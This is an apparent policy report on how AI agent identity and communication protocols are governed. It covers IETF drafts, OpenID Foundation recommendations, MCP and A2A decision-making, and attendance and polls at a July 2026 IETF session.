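| Are identifiers persistent, used across contexts or tied to real people? | Each agent has exactly one identifier. Tokens SHOULD contain little personal information, but a user may have the same account number everywhere | Partly answered |
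| What consent does it require before sharing personal data? | The user approves the agent's access at the start, and operators MUST keep her identity from unrelated services. Agents can pass on narrower tokens without asking her again | Partly answered |
| Does it expose identifiers that make selective blocking easier? | Yes, because services have to know which agent is asking. Each operator sets its own policy on whom to refuse | Left open |
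| Can someone who was harmed get redress without undue harm to others' privacy? | Audit logs MUST exist and record the user an agent acts for. Operators decide most of the rest | Left open |

Human rights reviewers and safety researchers may disagree on the question about blocking. A human rights reviewer would see danger in an identifier that makes an agent easy to block, since a government could order every website to refuse an agent that helps people find banned news. A safety researcher would want websites to be able to refuse a malfunctioning agent quickly. The draft could probably meet both concerns in part by requiring a service that refuses an agent to give the reason, as the 451 code does for web pages.

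The disagreement over redress is sharper. Grover and ten Oever conclude that a protocol that lets people trace actions to individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights". Taken literally, this would count against the draft's requirement that logs record the user. But their example is a protocol that adds personal information to the data it sends, which would affect everyone who uses it. A log that stays with one company exposes much less, particularly if the company seals it until there is a dispute. The traveller's account number in each token is closer to their example, because every service that receives the token can read it.

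They also object specifically to tracing individuals, so their objection would not usually apply to a log that records only which company operates an agent.

### Safety questions missing from the list

Grover and ten Oever mainly had in mind protocols that people use to communicate, where the usual dangers are surveillance, censorship and exclusion. Agents add the danger that software has too much authority or keeps it for too long. The question under the last heading in RFC 9620 is whether the designers have considered potential negative consequences. A reviewer could raise almost anything there, but the question is unlikely to alert an engineer to a problem they have not already thought of. A list for agent protocols would need at least four more questions, none of which the July draft fully settles.

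1. Can a person stop an agent, and how long will it take before every service refuses it?
2. Does each agent in a chain hold no more authority than the one before it?
3. Which actions need a person's approval, and who decides?
4. If an agent acts on its own behalf, which person or organisation is responsible for it?

A privacy advocate would have reason to support the first question too, because if the traveller cannot stop the hotel agent, she also cannot stop it from passing on her details. RFC 9620 covers consent before a protocol shares personal data but not how someone withdraws that consent.

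Adding these questions to the guidelines would be slow, because a new edition would need the research group's consensus again, and RFC 9620 came out almost three years after Perkins reviewed version 10. A reviewer could instead send the answers to the WIMSE mailing list, with a proposed sentence for each gap. The reviewer could still use HRPC to test the questions on people who study censorship, because a good answer to the first question creates a new risk. If every service promptly enforces revocations, whoever controls the revocation list can cut off anyone's agent, including a dissident's. A reviewer should therefore also ask who may revoke an agent's authority, and whether its user will learn who did it and why.

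## The OpenID Foundation's work on AI identity

Since 2025, people at the OpenID Foundation have been asking how to stop an agent and who should be accountable for it. Most of them work for companies that sell or run sign-in systems. Their AI community group is not allowed to write standards, but it produced a white paper in October 2025 and sent recommendations to NIST in March 2026. A safety researcher would agree with much of both documents, but a privacy advocate would agree with less, particularly in the recommendations.

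### Sign-in, wallets and a community group

The foundation's main standard, OpenID Connect, adds identity to OAuth. An OAuth token specifies what an app may do but doesn't necessarily identify the user. With OpenID Connect, a website also receives a signed statement identifying the user's account, so it can log her in without seeing her password. Billions of people use OpenID Connect, according to the foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). The foundation also maintains a stricter profile of OAuth for bank accounts and a protocol that many wallets use to present credentials to websites. An agent that signs the traveller in, shows her licence or moves her money depends on these standards because the services it deals with already use them.

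The community group grew out of a conversation that Jeff Lombardo of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, prompted at a 2025 identity conference. According to the OpenID Foundation, the organisers worried that AI developers and identity engineers were working separately and would repeat old mistakes. The first design of MCP, for example, had no authentication.

Besides looking for gaps in standards, the group may agree on terminology, track government regulation and publish its findings. Its charter also commits it to consent-based use cases that protect individuals' privacy, and a privacy advocate could cite that commitment when asking for time on the agenda.

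The group's original chairs were Lombardo, Atul Tulshibagwale of the security company SGNL, and Tobin South, who worked at both Stanford and WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software. The OpenID Foundation now lists only Lombardo and Tulshibagwale, who has moved to CrowdStrike, so the group no longer has a chair with a university post.

The OpenID Foundation lists about 190 individuals and 23 organisations that have signed the participation agreement. The organisations all appear to be companies, including Okta, Cisco, Visa and Workday. The list omits the individuals' employers, so it understates how many companies take part. Lombardo, for instance, signed as an individual. Flanagan, who objects to building detailed records for liability, has also signed.

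### What the white paper found

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) has 21 names on its title page. South was the lead editor, and WorkOS contributed his time. Most of the other authors came from industry, but they also included Alex Pentland, a computer scientist known for his research at MIT, and Jiaxin Pei of Stanford. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, a joint project with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, collaborated on the paper, and Ginny Fahs and Ben Moskowitz of Consumer Reports are among its authors.

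South also brought AI governance research into the paper. He cites an earlier paper on delegation to agents, which he wrote with the AI governance researcher Alan Chan, for one of the main recommendations. This is that agents should stop impersonating their users and act under authority that users have explicitly delegated. He also cites Chan's proposal for giving AI systems IDs.

South and his co-authors concluded that existing standards work well when an agent stays inside one organisation and its user is present. They listed eight problems that arise outside those conditions, including long delegation chains and agents that sign in as the user. They also warned that vendors might each build their own identity system for agents, and that agents that click through web pages bypass the controls on API access.

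Agents that serve a whole team pose one of the less familiar problems, because OAuth assumes that one person grants access. For example, a chief financial officer might add an agent to a chat channel, where it answers questions using her permissions.

| Person in the channel | Budget | Forecasts | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor | Yes | No | No |

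If the contractor asks about salaries, the agent can look them up and post them for everyone to read. The safe rule is to use only the access that everyone in the channel shares, which here covers only the budget. But under this rule, adding one contractor makes the agent less useful to everybody else. No widely used protocol supports this rule.

### Narrowing a token without asking the server

In the OAuth booking, the trip agent asked a server for each narrower token. South and his co-authors also describe tokens, such as macaroons, that an agent can narrow by itself.

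1. The server creates a token for $900 and uses a secret key to compute a signature on it.
2. The trip agent adds the line "at most $400, rooms only". It computes a new signature from the old signature and the added line.
3. It gives the hotel agent the longer token and the new signature, and keeps the old signature to itself.
4. The hotel agent can add further limits. It cannot delete the $400 limit, because it would need the old signature, which it cannot work out from the new one.
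5. A service that has the secret key recomputes each signature in turn and checks that the last one matches.

This is faster than going back to the server and guarantees attenuation, but its weakness is revocation. The server has no record of the hotel agent's token, so when the traveller withdraws her consent, no message automatically reaches everyone holding a copy. The paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" and suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If the hotel agent's token works for one booking, the agent can book at most one room before a late revocation takes effect. But someone still has to count the uses, and three hotel agents with one booking each could reserve three rooms.

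### Approving every action, or setting rules in advance

South and his co-authors think that asking a person to approve each action will fail. They describe a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes in seconds, and nobody will read hundreds of prompts. They propose that people set limits beforehand, such as a budget and a list of permitted campaigns, and then review only unusual or risky requests.

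They also suggest that users give instructions in ordinary language, which an AI model would translate into formal rules. The system would enforce those rules reliably even if the agent misunderstood its task, but the translation could be wrong. If the traveller asks for "somewhere reasonable near the interview" and the model turns that into a $600 limit, the system will enforce that limit even if it isn't what she meant. She would need to see the number before approving it.

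Reece's proposal that each approval cover one exact action can be reconciled with this if people set rules for routine actions and give exact approvals for the few that are expensive or hard to undo. Deciding which actions need exact approval is the difficult part, and both proposals mostly leave it to whoever deploys the agent.

### Tracing actions to accountable parties

A subgroup on threats, chaired by Sarah Cecchetti of the security company Semperis, wrote the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Its most important recommendation is that agents should have their own identities and never borrow a person's credentials. Members reported that private equity firms had given AI assistants their partners' logins to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers had agents deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters. The logs then show a person doing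 work that software did. These reports are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them, but they describe a common practice.

The subgroup wanted an agent's credentials and every log entry to identify both the software and the person or organisation it acts for. It also wanted systems to record the permissions granted, any narrowing of them along the way, and the final decision to allow or refuse the action. Agent identity "must be linked to a human or corporation for purposes of liability". The July version of the WIMSE draft has no such rule for an agent acting on its own behalf, so a safety researcher could cite this sentence to argue for one.

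The subgroup also asked for a kill switch that revokes one agent's identity in real time without affecting its user's account. It also wanted an official maximum lifetime for tokens, normally measured in minutes. Members had seen agent tokens that lasted four months.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) puts the foundation in a large group of respondents, with Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson, that wanted verifiable identities for agents. The think tanks FAI and CSET made a different argument, that nobody should rely on a model to refuse malicious instructions, since attacks that adapt to the defences succeed more than 90% of the time. The subgroup likewise thought that even a model that resists every such attack is unsafe if it has too many permissions.

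### The argument against burdensome mandates

The subgroup ended by insisting that its list of threats was not an argument for "heavy-handed regulation". It feared that strict requirements would drive development elsewhere or push companies towards insecure workarounds. There is some evidence for the second fear, as members said that identity teams get only days to connect agents to company systems and fall back on old API keys, so a slow approval process could well lead to more shared passwords.

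The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. Companies skip controls because their competitors are moving quickly. Voluntary guidance does not change that, but a rule that binds every competitor might. The subgroup itself complained that companies have weak incentives to make their products work together and that release cycles "effectively turn production users into testers".

Guidance would most help buyers with bargaining power. The subgroup wanted NIST to state plainly that sharing credentials with agents is unacceptable, so that companies could reject products that depend on it. A bank could use such a statement in a negotiation, but an individual traveller has to accept the agent as its maker offers it. The foundation's members include the vendors that new rules would bind, so this part of the submission deserves more scepticism than the technical advice.

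### Where privacy groups would object

South and his co-authors note that the records needed for audits can also be used to build profiles of people. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy, but say that fitting these into existing standards is a significant challenge. They also worry that websites might admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones. Their discussion is short, but it describes a problem that privacy advocates would recognise.

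The NIST submission has no comparable discussion. It recommends that systems log the person at the start of each chain but proposes no limits on who may read the logs or how long companies keep them. For revocation, it recommends either published lists or "real-time introspection", in which the service checks a token with the issuer while handling a request. This is the "phoning home" that privacy groups oppose. The subgroup could have recommended lists wherever they are fast enough.

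Its proposal for a "trust fabric" raises a different concern, that a small guesthouse has no contract with the traveller's provider and so no reason to accept its tokens. The subgroup gives OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's own standards, as an example of a solution. The guesthouse could choose to trust a travel association, which would sign a statement vouching for the provider's keys and limiting what the provider may certify. The guesthouse's software would check the signatures automatically.

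This would help small businesses, but the association would decide which providers to vouch for. The subgroup wants systems to refuse a request when such a check fails, so a new provider without a sponsor would be locked out. The subgroup replies that a household or small team could run its own version with a few trusted authorities. That helps people who control both ends of a connection, but an airline would not have to accept their version.

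### How findings reach binding text

The clearest example so far involves the IETF. Lombardo, Nick Steele and Aaron Parecki, three of the six people who wrote the agent draft that WIMSE adopted, had contributed to the white paper. A fourth, Pieter Kasselman, has signed the community group's participation agreement. The NIST submission linked to the draft four days after its first version appeared. The draft and the white paper have much in common, including a preference for delegation over impersonation. This overlap does not prove that the community group influenced the draft, since the same people already held these views when they joined.

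Some specific recommendations did not carry over into the July draft. In March, the subgroup asked for token lifetimes of minutes, but the draft still gave no figure. The white paper recommended limiting the number of uses, but the draft relies mostly on expiry. There may be good reasons for this, since the right lifetime varies between systems. But a participant who wants a particular sentence in the standard should propose it to WIMSE directly, even if the community group already agrees with it.

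Five contributors from different member organisations can propose a working group at the OpenID Foundation, according to its *Developing an OpenID Standard*. A seven-person Specifications Council then has 15 days to recommend accepting or rejecting the proposal, which counts as accepted if the council doesn't respond. The council may reject a proposal that lacks enough support to succeed, but the proposers can then ask the members to vote on it. The group's finished specification goes through a review of 45 or 60 days and a member vote. Five universities or digital-rights groups that joined the foundation could therefore propose a working group on, for example, giving an agent a separate pseudonym for each service it visits, though they would still need companies to adopt the result.

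The community group can get its work to governments much faster than this. Its threat subgroup discussed attacks on MCP at a meeting on 22 January, and the subgroup's list of these attacks appeared in the submission to NIST six weeks later.

### What an unaffiliated researcher can do

| Activity | What to sign | Membership needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read working groups' mailing-list archives | Nothing | No |
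| Contribute to the AI community group | Participation agreement | No |
| Comment on a working group's specification | Contribution agreement | No |
| Help propose a working group | Contribution agreement | Yes |
| Vote on a finished specification | Membership agreement | Yes |

Joining the community group is free, though processing the agreement can take a few days. Its calls are on Thursdays, often at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which is early evening in Europe and the middle of the night in Japan.

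Under *The OpenID Process* (2024), the OpenID Foundation's working groups will not review or acknowledge comments from anyone who has not signed the contribution agreement, whereas an outsider can e-mail an IETF working group's list. The OpenID agreement includes a patent promise, similar to W3C's, that covers only the working groups the signer names. An independent researcher without patents gives up very little by signing. A university employee may need approval from the university's lawyers, and the Foundation accepts no changes to the agreement's text.

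A contributor who is not a member counts towards consensus but cannot take part in a formal vote. Other contributors may remove anyone who misses three meetings in a row without taking leave. The attendance rule is easier to meet for employees who attend as part of their job than for academics who have to teach at the same hour.

The OpenID Foundation is a trade association, and even its board's "community representative" works for Scytáles, an identity company. But its *Organizational Documents and Policies* describe some help for outsiders. People without an employer's support can ask the foundation to pay their travel when they represent it at approved events. Members may also donate money for a specific project, and if the foundation accepts the donation, it publishes the results. A charity that joined could offer to pay for a privacy analysis of agent tokens.

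## MCP, A2A and the foundations that govern them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), two protocols that agents use, began inside companies. The Linux Foundation now hosts both, and company engineers still decide what goes into them. Outsiders can contribute without paying, and some decisions take only weeks. But people who disagree with a decision have weaker rights than they would at the IETF or W3C.

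### What the two protocols do

The airline in the traveller's booking could support MCP by running a server that offers two tools, one for searching flights and one for buying a ticket. The trip agent gets a list of tools from the server, passes it to its language model, and calls the tool the model picks. The airline builds one server, and any agent that supports MCP can use it.

With A2A, the trip agent could hand work to the hotel agent as follows.

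1. The company behind the hotel agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it.
2. The trip agent reads the card and decides that the hotel agent is suitable.
3. It sends a task, such as finding one room near the interview for at most $400.
4. The hotel agent does the work and returns the result.

Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). A signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but the agent may still do something other than what the card describes. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, already uses A2A to pass tasks to other apps.

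### What a board seat buys

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. A2A moved there in August 2026. By then the foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at launch, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

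Members' rights depend on how much they pay. The figures below are from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. The lower fee in each range is for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Fee | Governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000–370,000 | One guaranteed seat each; all eight places are taken |
| Gold | $200,000–220,000 | Members elect someone to a shared seat |
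| Silver | $5,000–95,000, by number of employees | No seat, but may nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No seat and no vote |

The Platinum members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has a seat on the Technical Committee, which reviews new projects.

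These seats give no control over either protocol. The board decides budgets, investments and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, as Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when MCP moved. The board has set up seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust, security and privacy, and traceability. They send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee. Members of every tier may join them (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*), so a digital-rights group that qualified as an Associate could take part for free. Its proposals would still need a separate route into the text of MCP or A2A.

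### Who controls MCP's text

Seats in the technical governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer. Each Maintainer looks after one area, such as a software library. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on the specification. Lead Maintainers have no term limit, can veto any decision, and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers. MCP's rules give Lead Maintainers the title "Benevolent Dictator for Life", which other open-source projects have also used.

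The two Lead Maintainers, who have the final say, are David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Soria Parra works for Anthropic and, according to Builder Daily (2026), a small news digest, so does Delimarsky. Anthropic has no reserved seat but apparently employs both. The six other Core Maintainers include Paul Carleton of Anthropic, Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to these rules. Two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must then approve it after at least five days of comment, and a Linux Foundation legal entity must agree. The other Core Maintainers can therefore block a change.

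Under the Model Context Protocol proposal that set up this system, seats go to individuals partly to prevent "capture by any single organization." The rule stops a company from claiming a seat as its own, but one company's employees can still hold several.

### How MCP accepts a change

When the formal process began in July 2025, anyone could file a proposal as an issue on GitHub, where the project keeps its text, and maintainers looked through the issues for ones to sponsor. The project has since made the first step harder. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, whose sponsorship rules follow a revision proposed in September 2026, a proposal now goes through these steps.

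1. The author takes the idea to the MCP working group that covers the subject, in its chat channel or at a meeting.
2. If the group reaches consensus, it sponsors the proposal and names someone to steer it.
3. The author writes the proposal and builds a working prototype.
4. The Core Maintainers accept it, reject it or return it with comments.
5. The author adds the final wording and completes an example implementation. If the change affects how the protocol behaves, someone must also write tests that account for every MUST and SHOULD.

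Authors who do not belong to the project's GitHub organisation have to ask a group leader or the sponsor to open the formal request and name them as the author. If no group sponsors a proposal within 180 days, the project closes it, though the author can revive it later.

MCP's Agents group is now only an interest group, and interest groups cannot sponsor proposals. Anyone with a proposal about agents would have to persuade an existing working group to sponsor it or help start a new one.

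Working-group leaders can also close a proposal that does not fit the project's roadmap. They must give reasons, and the author can appeal to the Core Maintainers.

### How MCP adapted OAuth

MCP's maintainers added authorization based on OAuth, which did not quite fit. Developers normally register an app with each service in advance, but an MCP agent may connect to a server that the agent's developer has never heard of. According to Nalley, Carleton explained at an October 2025 conference that attackers could exploit this to trick people into granting access.

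One accepted remedy uses what OAuth developers call client ID metadata documents. Suppose the trip agent, made by TripCo, connects to a new airline.

1. TripCo publishes a file on its own website with the agent's name and the web addresses that may receive approval codes.
2. The agent sends the traveller to the airline's authorization server and gives the file's address as its identifier.
3. The server fetches the file and asks the traveller whether to approve the agent, showing her its name and domain.
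4. If she approves, the server sends the one-time code only to an address listed in the file.

An impostor can still call itself TripCo, but it cannot put a file on TripCo's website, so its request will come from a different domain. This protects the traveller only if she notices the domain, and a lookalike domain may fool her. Like a Web Bot Auth signature, the identifier reveals little about her unless she runs her own agent from her own domain.

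The Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists this proposal as final and dates it to 7 July 2025, but gives no author or acceptance date. When the formal process began that month, proposals were public GitHub issues, so anyone with an account could comment, but the maintainers made the decision.

Other proposals give a better idea of how fast the project can move. Soria Parra submitted the governance rules on 8 July 2025, and the project announced them on 31 July. MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show forms and dashboards inside a conversation, took 66 days from proposal to launch. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and shipped it in their own products. A privacy proposal without that support would probably take longer.

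MCP Apps could also affect how people approve an agent's actions. A hotel could use it to show the traveller a booking form with a "confirm" button in the agent's own window. Under the July draft of the IETF's agent framework, a click there is not enough to prove her approval.

Two less prominent changes also bear on safety and privacy. One supports the OAuth method by which a program gets its own token without a user involved. In that case, the IETF draft does not require any person or company to be accountable for the agent. The other documents how to send tracing identifiers, like those in the AUDIT proposal, with requests.

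Every MCP proposal must include a section on its security implications, even if there are none. The template has no equivalent section for privacy. Adding one would require a proposal and a sponsor, but it would be a small change that would make every later author consider privacy.

### Eight companies and A2A

A2A gives its votes to eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each appoints one employee to the Technical Steering Committee, according to a March 2026 copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*. Anyone may contribute code or documentation, but the committee chooses the maintainers and has the final say on technical matters.

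The committee tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. Half its members make a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide, so three members can settle a question if only four attend. An electronic vote held without a meeting needs five.

The companies' right to appoint the members is meant to be temporary. The Linux Foundation launched the project on 23 June 2025, and the rules call for a different arrangement from 18 months later, in late December 2026, or at another time the committee chooses. The committee could hold elections, give seats to subproject leaders, choose another method or keep the present companies. Its meetings are supposed to be open to the public, so a consumer organisation could ask for an elected seat before the committee decides.

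### Why shipped protocols resist a new IETF layer

At the IETF's July session in Vienna, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would "re-plumb" onto a new protocol. Those communities already have a very large installed base. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which was announcing an MCP certification at the time, has a stake in that figure.

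In the request for the session, Krishnan and eight others proposed a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents, or between agents and tools. It would run on newer IETF transport protocols such as QUIC, which already carries much of the Web's traffic. They thought the open-source projects could adopt the protocol.

An IETF session protocol would have brought back sessions while MCP was removing them. MCP's maintainers have accepted one proposal to make the protocol "stateless" and another, from March 2026, to remove sessions. In a stateless design, each request contains everything the server needs. If the traveller's agent is halfway through buying a ticket, the airline gives it a reference, which the agent sends back with its next request. Any of the airline's computers can then handle that request, which makes a busy service easier to run.

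A2A may have more use for sessions, because one agent can spend hours on another's task. It also has an easier way to adopt an IETF protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation pointed out that developers can write a "binding", which sends A2A messages over a different transport without changing their meaning. An IETF protocol could start as an optional binding.

The session's nine proponents planned to coordinate through people active in both the IETF and the open-source projects. Several of the proponents had already worked closely with those projects, according to their request. But none of them was an MCP Core Maintainer or held an A2A steering seat in March. Those with company e-mail addresses worked for Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile.

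OAuth is a better example of how IETF work gets into these projects. It was finished, companies already used it, and it solved a problem that MCP had. A safety researcher who gets a rule into an OAuth standard may therefore influence MCP without joining the project, if MCP's maintainers adopt that standard.

### Agent names and sign-in

The Agent Name Service (ANS) began as a draft submitted to the IETF in 2025. It moved to the Linux Foundation in November 2026, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. ANS ties each version of an agent to a domain name, as in `ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com`. The operator proves that it controls the domain and receives certificates for the agent, and the registration goes into a public log. A hotel dealing with the agent can then check that its registration exists and hasn't been revoked, and that the agent holds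 the right key.

ANS does not determine what an agent may do. Anyone can read its log, which helps with accountability but could also expose a person who registers an agent under her own domain.

Three of the five people on the project's first steering committee work for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and so may gain if every agent needs one. The project must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. MCP's governance rules have no such limit.

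The FIDO Alliance has two groups working on agents. The Agentic Authentication group is working on how people can let an agent sign in for them without giving it their passwords, and how they can revoke that access. The payments group is starting from two contributions, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, only members can take part in either group. The page does not list the groups' chairs or their employers.

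Outsiders therefore have less access to FIDO's work than to MCP's, although FIDO's subject matters at least as much to the traveller. If agents have a safe way to sign in, websites will find it easier to refuse agents that use a customer's password.

### NIST's preference for industry-led standards

In February 2026 NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST presented it as a way to strengthen American dominance in AI. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the initiative has three priorities:

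- promoting industry-led agent standards and US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting community-driven, open-source protocols for agents
- research on agent security and identity

MCP and A2A are obvious candidates for the open-source part. If NIST eventually recommends them in its guidance, cautious buyers may start to require them, which would make their maintainers' decisions matter more. None of the priorities mentions consumers or civil society.

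Groups outside industry can still advise an industry-led process. NIST accepted comments on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April, and think tanks were among those that responded. Commenting is free, but NIST does not write the protocols, so a commenter who wants a particular rule in MCP has to convince its maintainers.

### What outsiders gain and lose

The Agentic AI Foundation's main argument for this model is that nobody wants to depend on a competitor's protocol. When one company owns a protocol, everyone who builds on it has to accept that company's plans and release dates. More than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, support A2A, and the foundation doubts they would stay if one of them controlled it. The foundation's executive director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open".

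This protects companies from one another but does less for the traveller, who would have no vote and whose interests may differ from those of every company. For example, all the companies might prefer to keep detailed logs for as long as they like.

Supporters can make a better case on practical grounds. Contributing is free, and a good prototype can count for more than years of attending meetings. MCP also normally requires a test before a new mandatory rule becomes final, which is stricter than anything the IETF requires. Anyone may write that test, so a safety researcher could write one to check, for instance, that a server refuses an expired token.

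The weaknesses appear when someone objects.

| | MCP | A2A | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Anyone, but a working group must normally sponsor it | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who decides | Core Maintainers vote; Lead Maintainers can veto | Eight company representatives | Chairs judge rough consensus; the steering group approves |
| What happens to an objection | The author records it | The committee can outvote it | The group must answer it, and the objector can appeal |

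A duty to record an objection is much weaker than a duty to answer it. MCP's Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public, but dissenters have no equivalent of W3C's formal objection. If MCP's maintainers had made the decision about visibility in TLS 1.3, a few of them could have approved or rejected the banks' proposal in one meeting, so the speed does not consistently favour either side.

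MCP has no counterpart to the IRTF's human rights group or to W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviewed the Digital Credentials API from outside. Anyone could apply the IRTF group's human rights guidelines to MCP's public text, but the maintainers would have no obligation to respond.

Much of MCP's discussion happens on Discord, a chat service, and the project may keep some channels private. A2A's governance file calls chat "ephemeral" and asks people to discuss significant changes on GitHub. Anyone can still read the 2016 e-mails in which the banks asked the IETF to keep static RSA, but someone who wants to know in ten years why MCP's maintainers made a decision may have more trouble.

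Dissenters are free to copy the specification, change it and publish a rival, but this works less well for a protocol than for ordinary software, because a protocol is useful mainly when other people use the same one. Writing an extension to MCP is more practical. A privacy group could write one that gives an agent a separate identifier at each service, and companies could adopt it without changing the core protocol, though they could also ignore it.

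*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that MCP, A2A and the IETF's work on delegation are together becoming an "authority layer" for the Internet, which determines how authority passes between people and machines. It calls for these efforts to share the principle that people should be able to verify who delegated what. It also asks who decides how responsibility is divided, and what choice people have when the negotiating parties are powerful companies. People who think MCP's maintainers have divided responsibility badly can currently file a proposal, but they need a working group to sponsor it.

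## Who attends and who decides in working groups

The IETF has no equivalent of MCP's Lead Maintainers, who can veto proposals, and anyone may join a session and object. But large companies can send many more people than a charity can. The Vienna session of 23 July 2026 on agent communication protocols ("agentproto") is a useful test of how much that advantage matters, because the IETF published its attendance list, poll results and draft minutes.

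### Counting the attendees

The IETF attendance list for this session has 368 names with self-reported affiliations. The proponents had expected 200 people. The whole Vienna meeting had 1,224 participants on site and 555 online (IETF, 2026), so about one in five attended this session.

The count below groups attendees by the employer they stated. Subsidiaries that share their parent's name count with the parent, so Huawei Canada counts as Huawei and Cisco Meraki as Cisco. Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, had five attendees and counts separately. "CMCC" counts as China Mobile, and anyone with two affiliations counts under the first. Attendees who stated no employer count as blank, even where the employer is easy to find.

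| Stated affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 31 | 8% |
| Cisco | 18 | 5% |
| China Mobile | 16 | 4% |
| Ericsson | 9 | 2% |
| Nokia | 9 | 2% |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and OpenAI together | 15 | 4% |
| US, British and EU government bodies | 12 | 3% |
| Universities and academic institutes | 32 | 9% |
| Civil-society and consumer organisations | 11 | 3% |
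| Left blank | 40 | 11% |
| Everyone else | 175 | 48% |

No company had as many as a tenth of the attendees, even counting Huawei and Futurewei together. Telecom operators and network equipment makers were much better represented than the companies whose agents most people use. The seven American companies in the table's sixth row had one fewer attendee in total than China Mobile.

Of the eleven civil-society attendees, four were from the IO Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit. Two each came from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy, and the South West Grid for Learning, a British charity concerned with children's safety online. The Internet Society, its Nigerian chapter and Consumers International sent one person each. The Internet Society is a borderline case of civil society because of its long association with the IETF. The count leaves out the Decentralized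 Identity Foundation, which is an industry group, and the registry that runs the .org domain.

Including the 32 academics raises the public-interest total to 43, or 12%. This is probably an overcount, since two of them came from a University of New Hampshire laboratory that tests companies' products. No affiliation on the list is recognisably an AI safety organisation, although Anthropic sent two people and OpenAI sent one. The US National Security Agency also sent two.

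The blank affiliations are a bigger problem than these borderline cases. They outnumber the Huawei attendees and are unlikely to be a random sample. Leslie Daigle, one of the session's two chairs, left hers blank, as did Henk Birkholz, the Fraunhofer researcher behind the AUDIT proposal. Ian Swett and David Schinazi also left theirs blank, but their RFCs from 2021 and 2022 give Google as their employer, so unless both have moved, Google had at least five people in the session, not three. A draft by Yang, Huang and colleagues on AI agents in 6G networks lists a Faye Liu among its Huawei authors, and the same name appears in Vienna without an employer. The figures in the table are therefore minimums for each company.

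### Who brought the proposal

Krishnan named nine proponents in the request for the session, some with personal e-mail addresses. According to the attendance list, three work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, China Mobile, Nokia and Five9, a maker of call-centre software. All eight people who presented slides worked for these companies. The request also cited seven Internet-Drafts. Draft names normally include the lead author's surname, and five of the seven include a proponent's.

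The proponents had more influence over the session than expected for a group their size because they wrote the charter text that everyone else had to argue about. As a result, Altanai Bisht had to use a turn at the microphone to argue that the work should include audit signals, which could help applications detect fake calls and other misuse.

The draft minutes rely on notes taken by two of the presenters, Kehan Yao of China Mobile and Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia. Both volunteered when the chairs asked, as anyone from a consumer organisation could have done, and their notes include plenty of criticism of the proposal.

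### How the attendees voted

The IETF draft minutes record six polls besides the votes for a working group (154 to 51) and against its proposed scope (124 to 38). Attendees agreed by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work and by 155 to 30 that the need for interoperability was clear. They were less sure that the problem was well understood and solvable (124 to 72) or that the planned documents were the right ones (92 to 58, with 49 giving no opinion).

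The minutes give only totals, so they do not show how any company's staff voted. But the six companies that employed the proponents had 77 people on the attendance list. Even if all 77 voted as a bloc to form the group, the result without them would still have been 77 to 51 in favour. The blanks weaken this calculation slightly, because a few of those 40 people may work for the same companies.

The vote on scope is better evidence of whether the 77 voted together. Their colleagues' text received only 38 votes, so at least 39 of them voted against it, expressed no opinion or did not vote. Some had probably left or were doing something else, since only 202 of the 368 people on the list answered that question. A company that had set out to pack the session would have made sure they answered.

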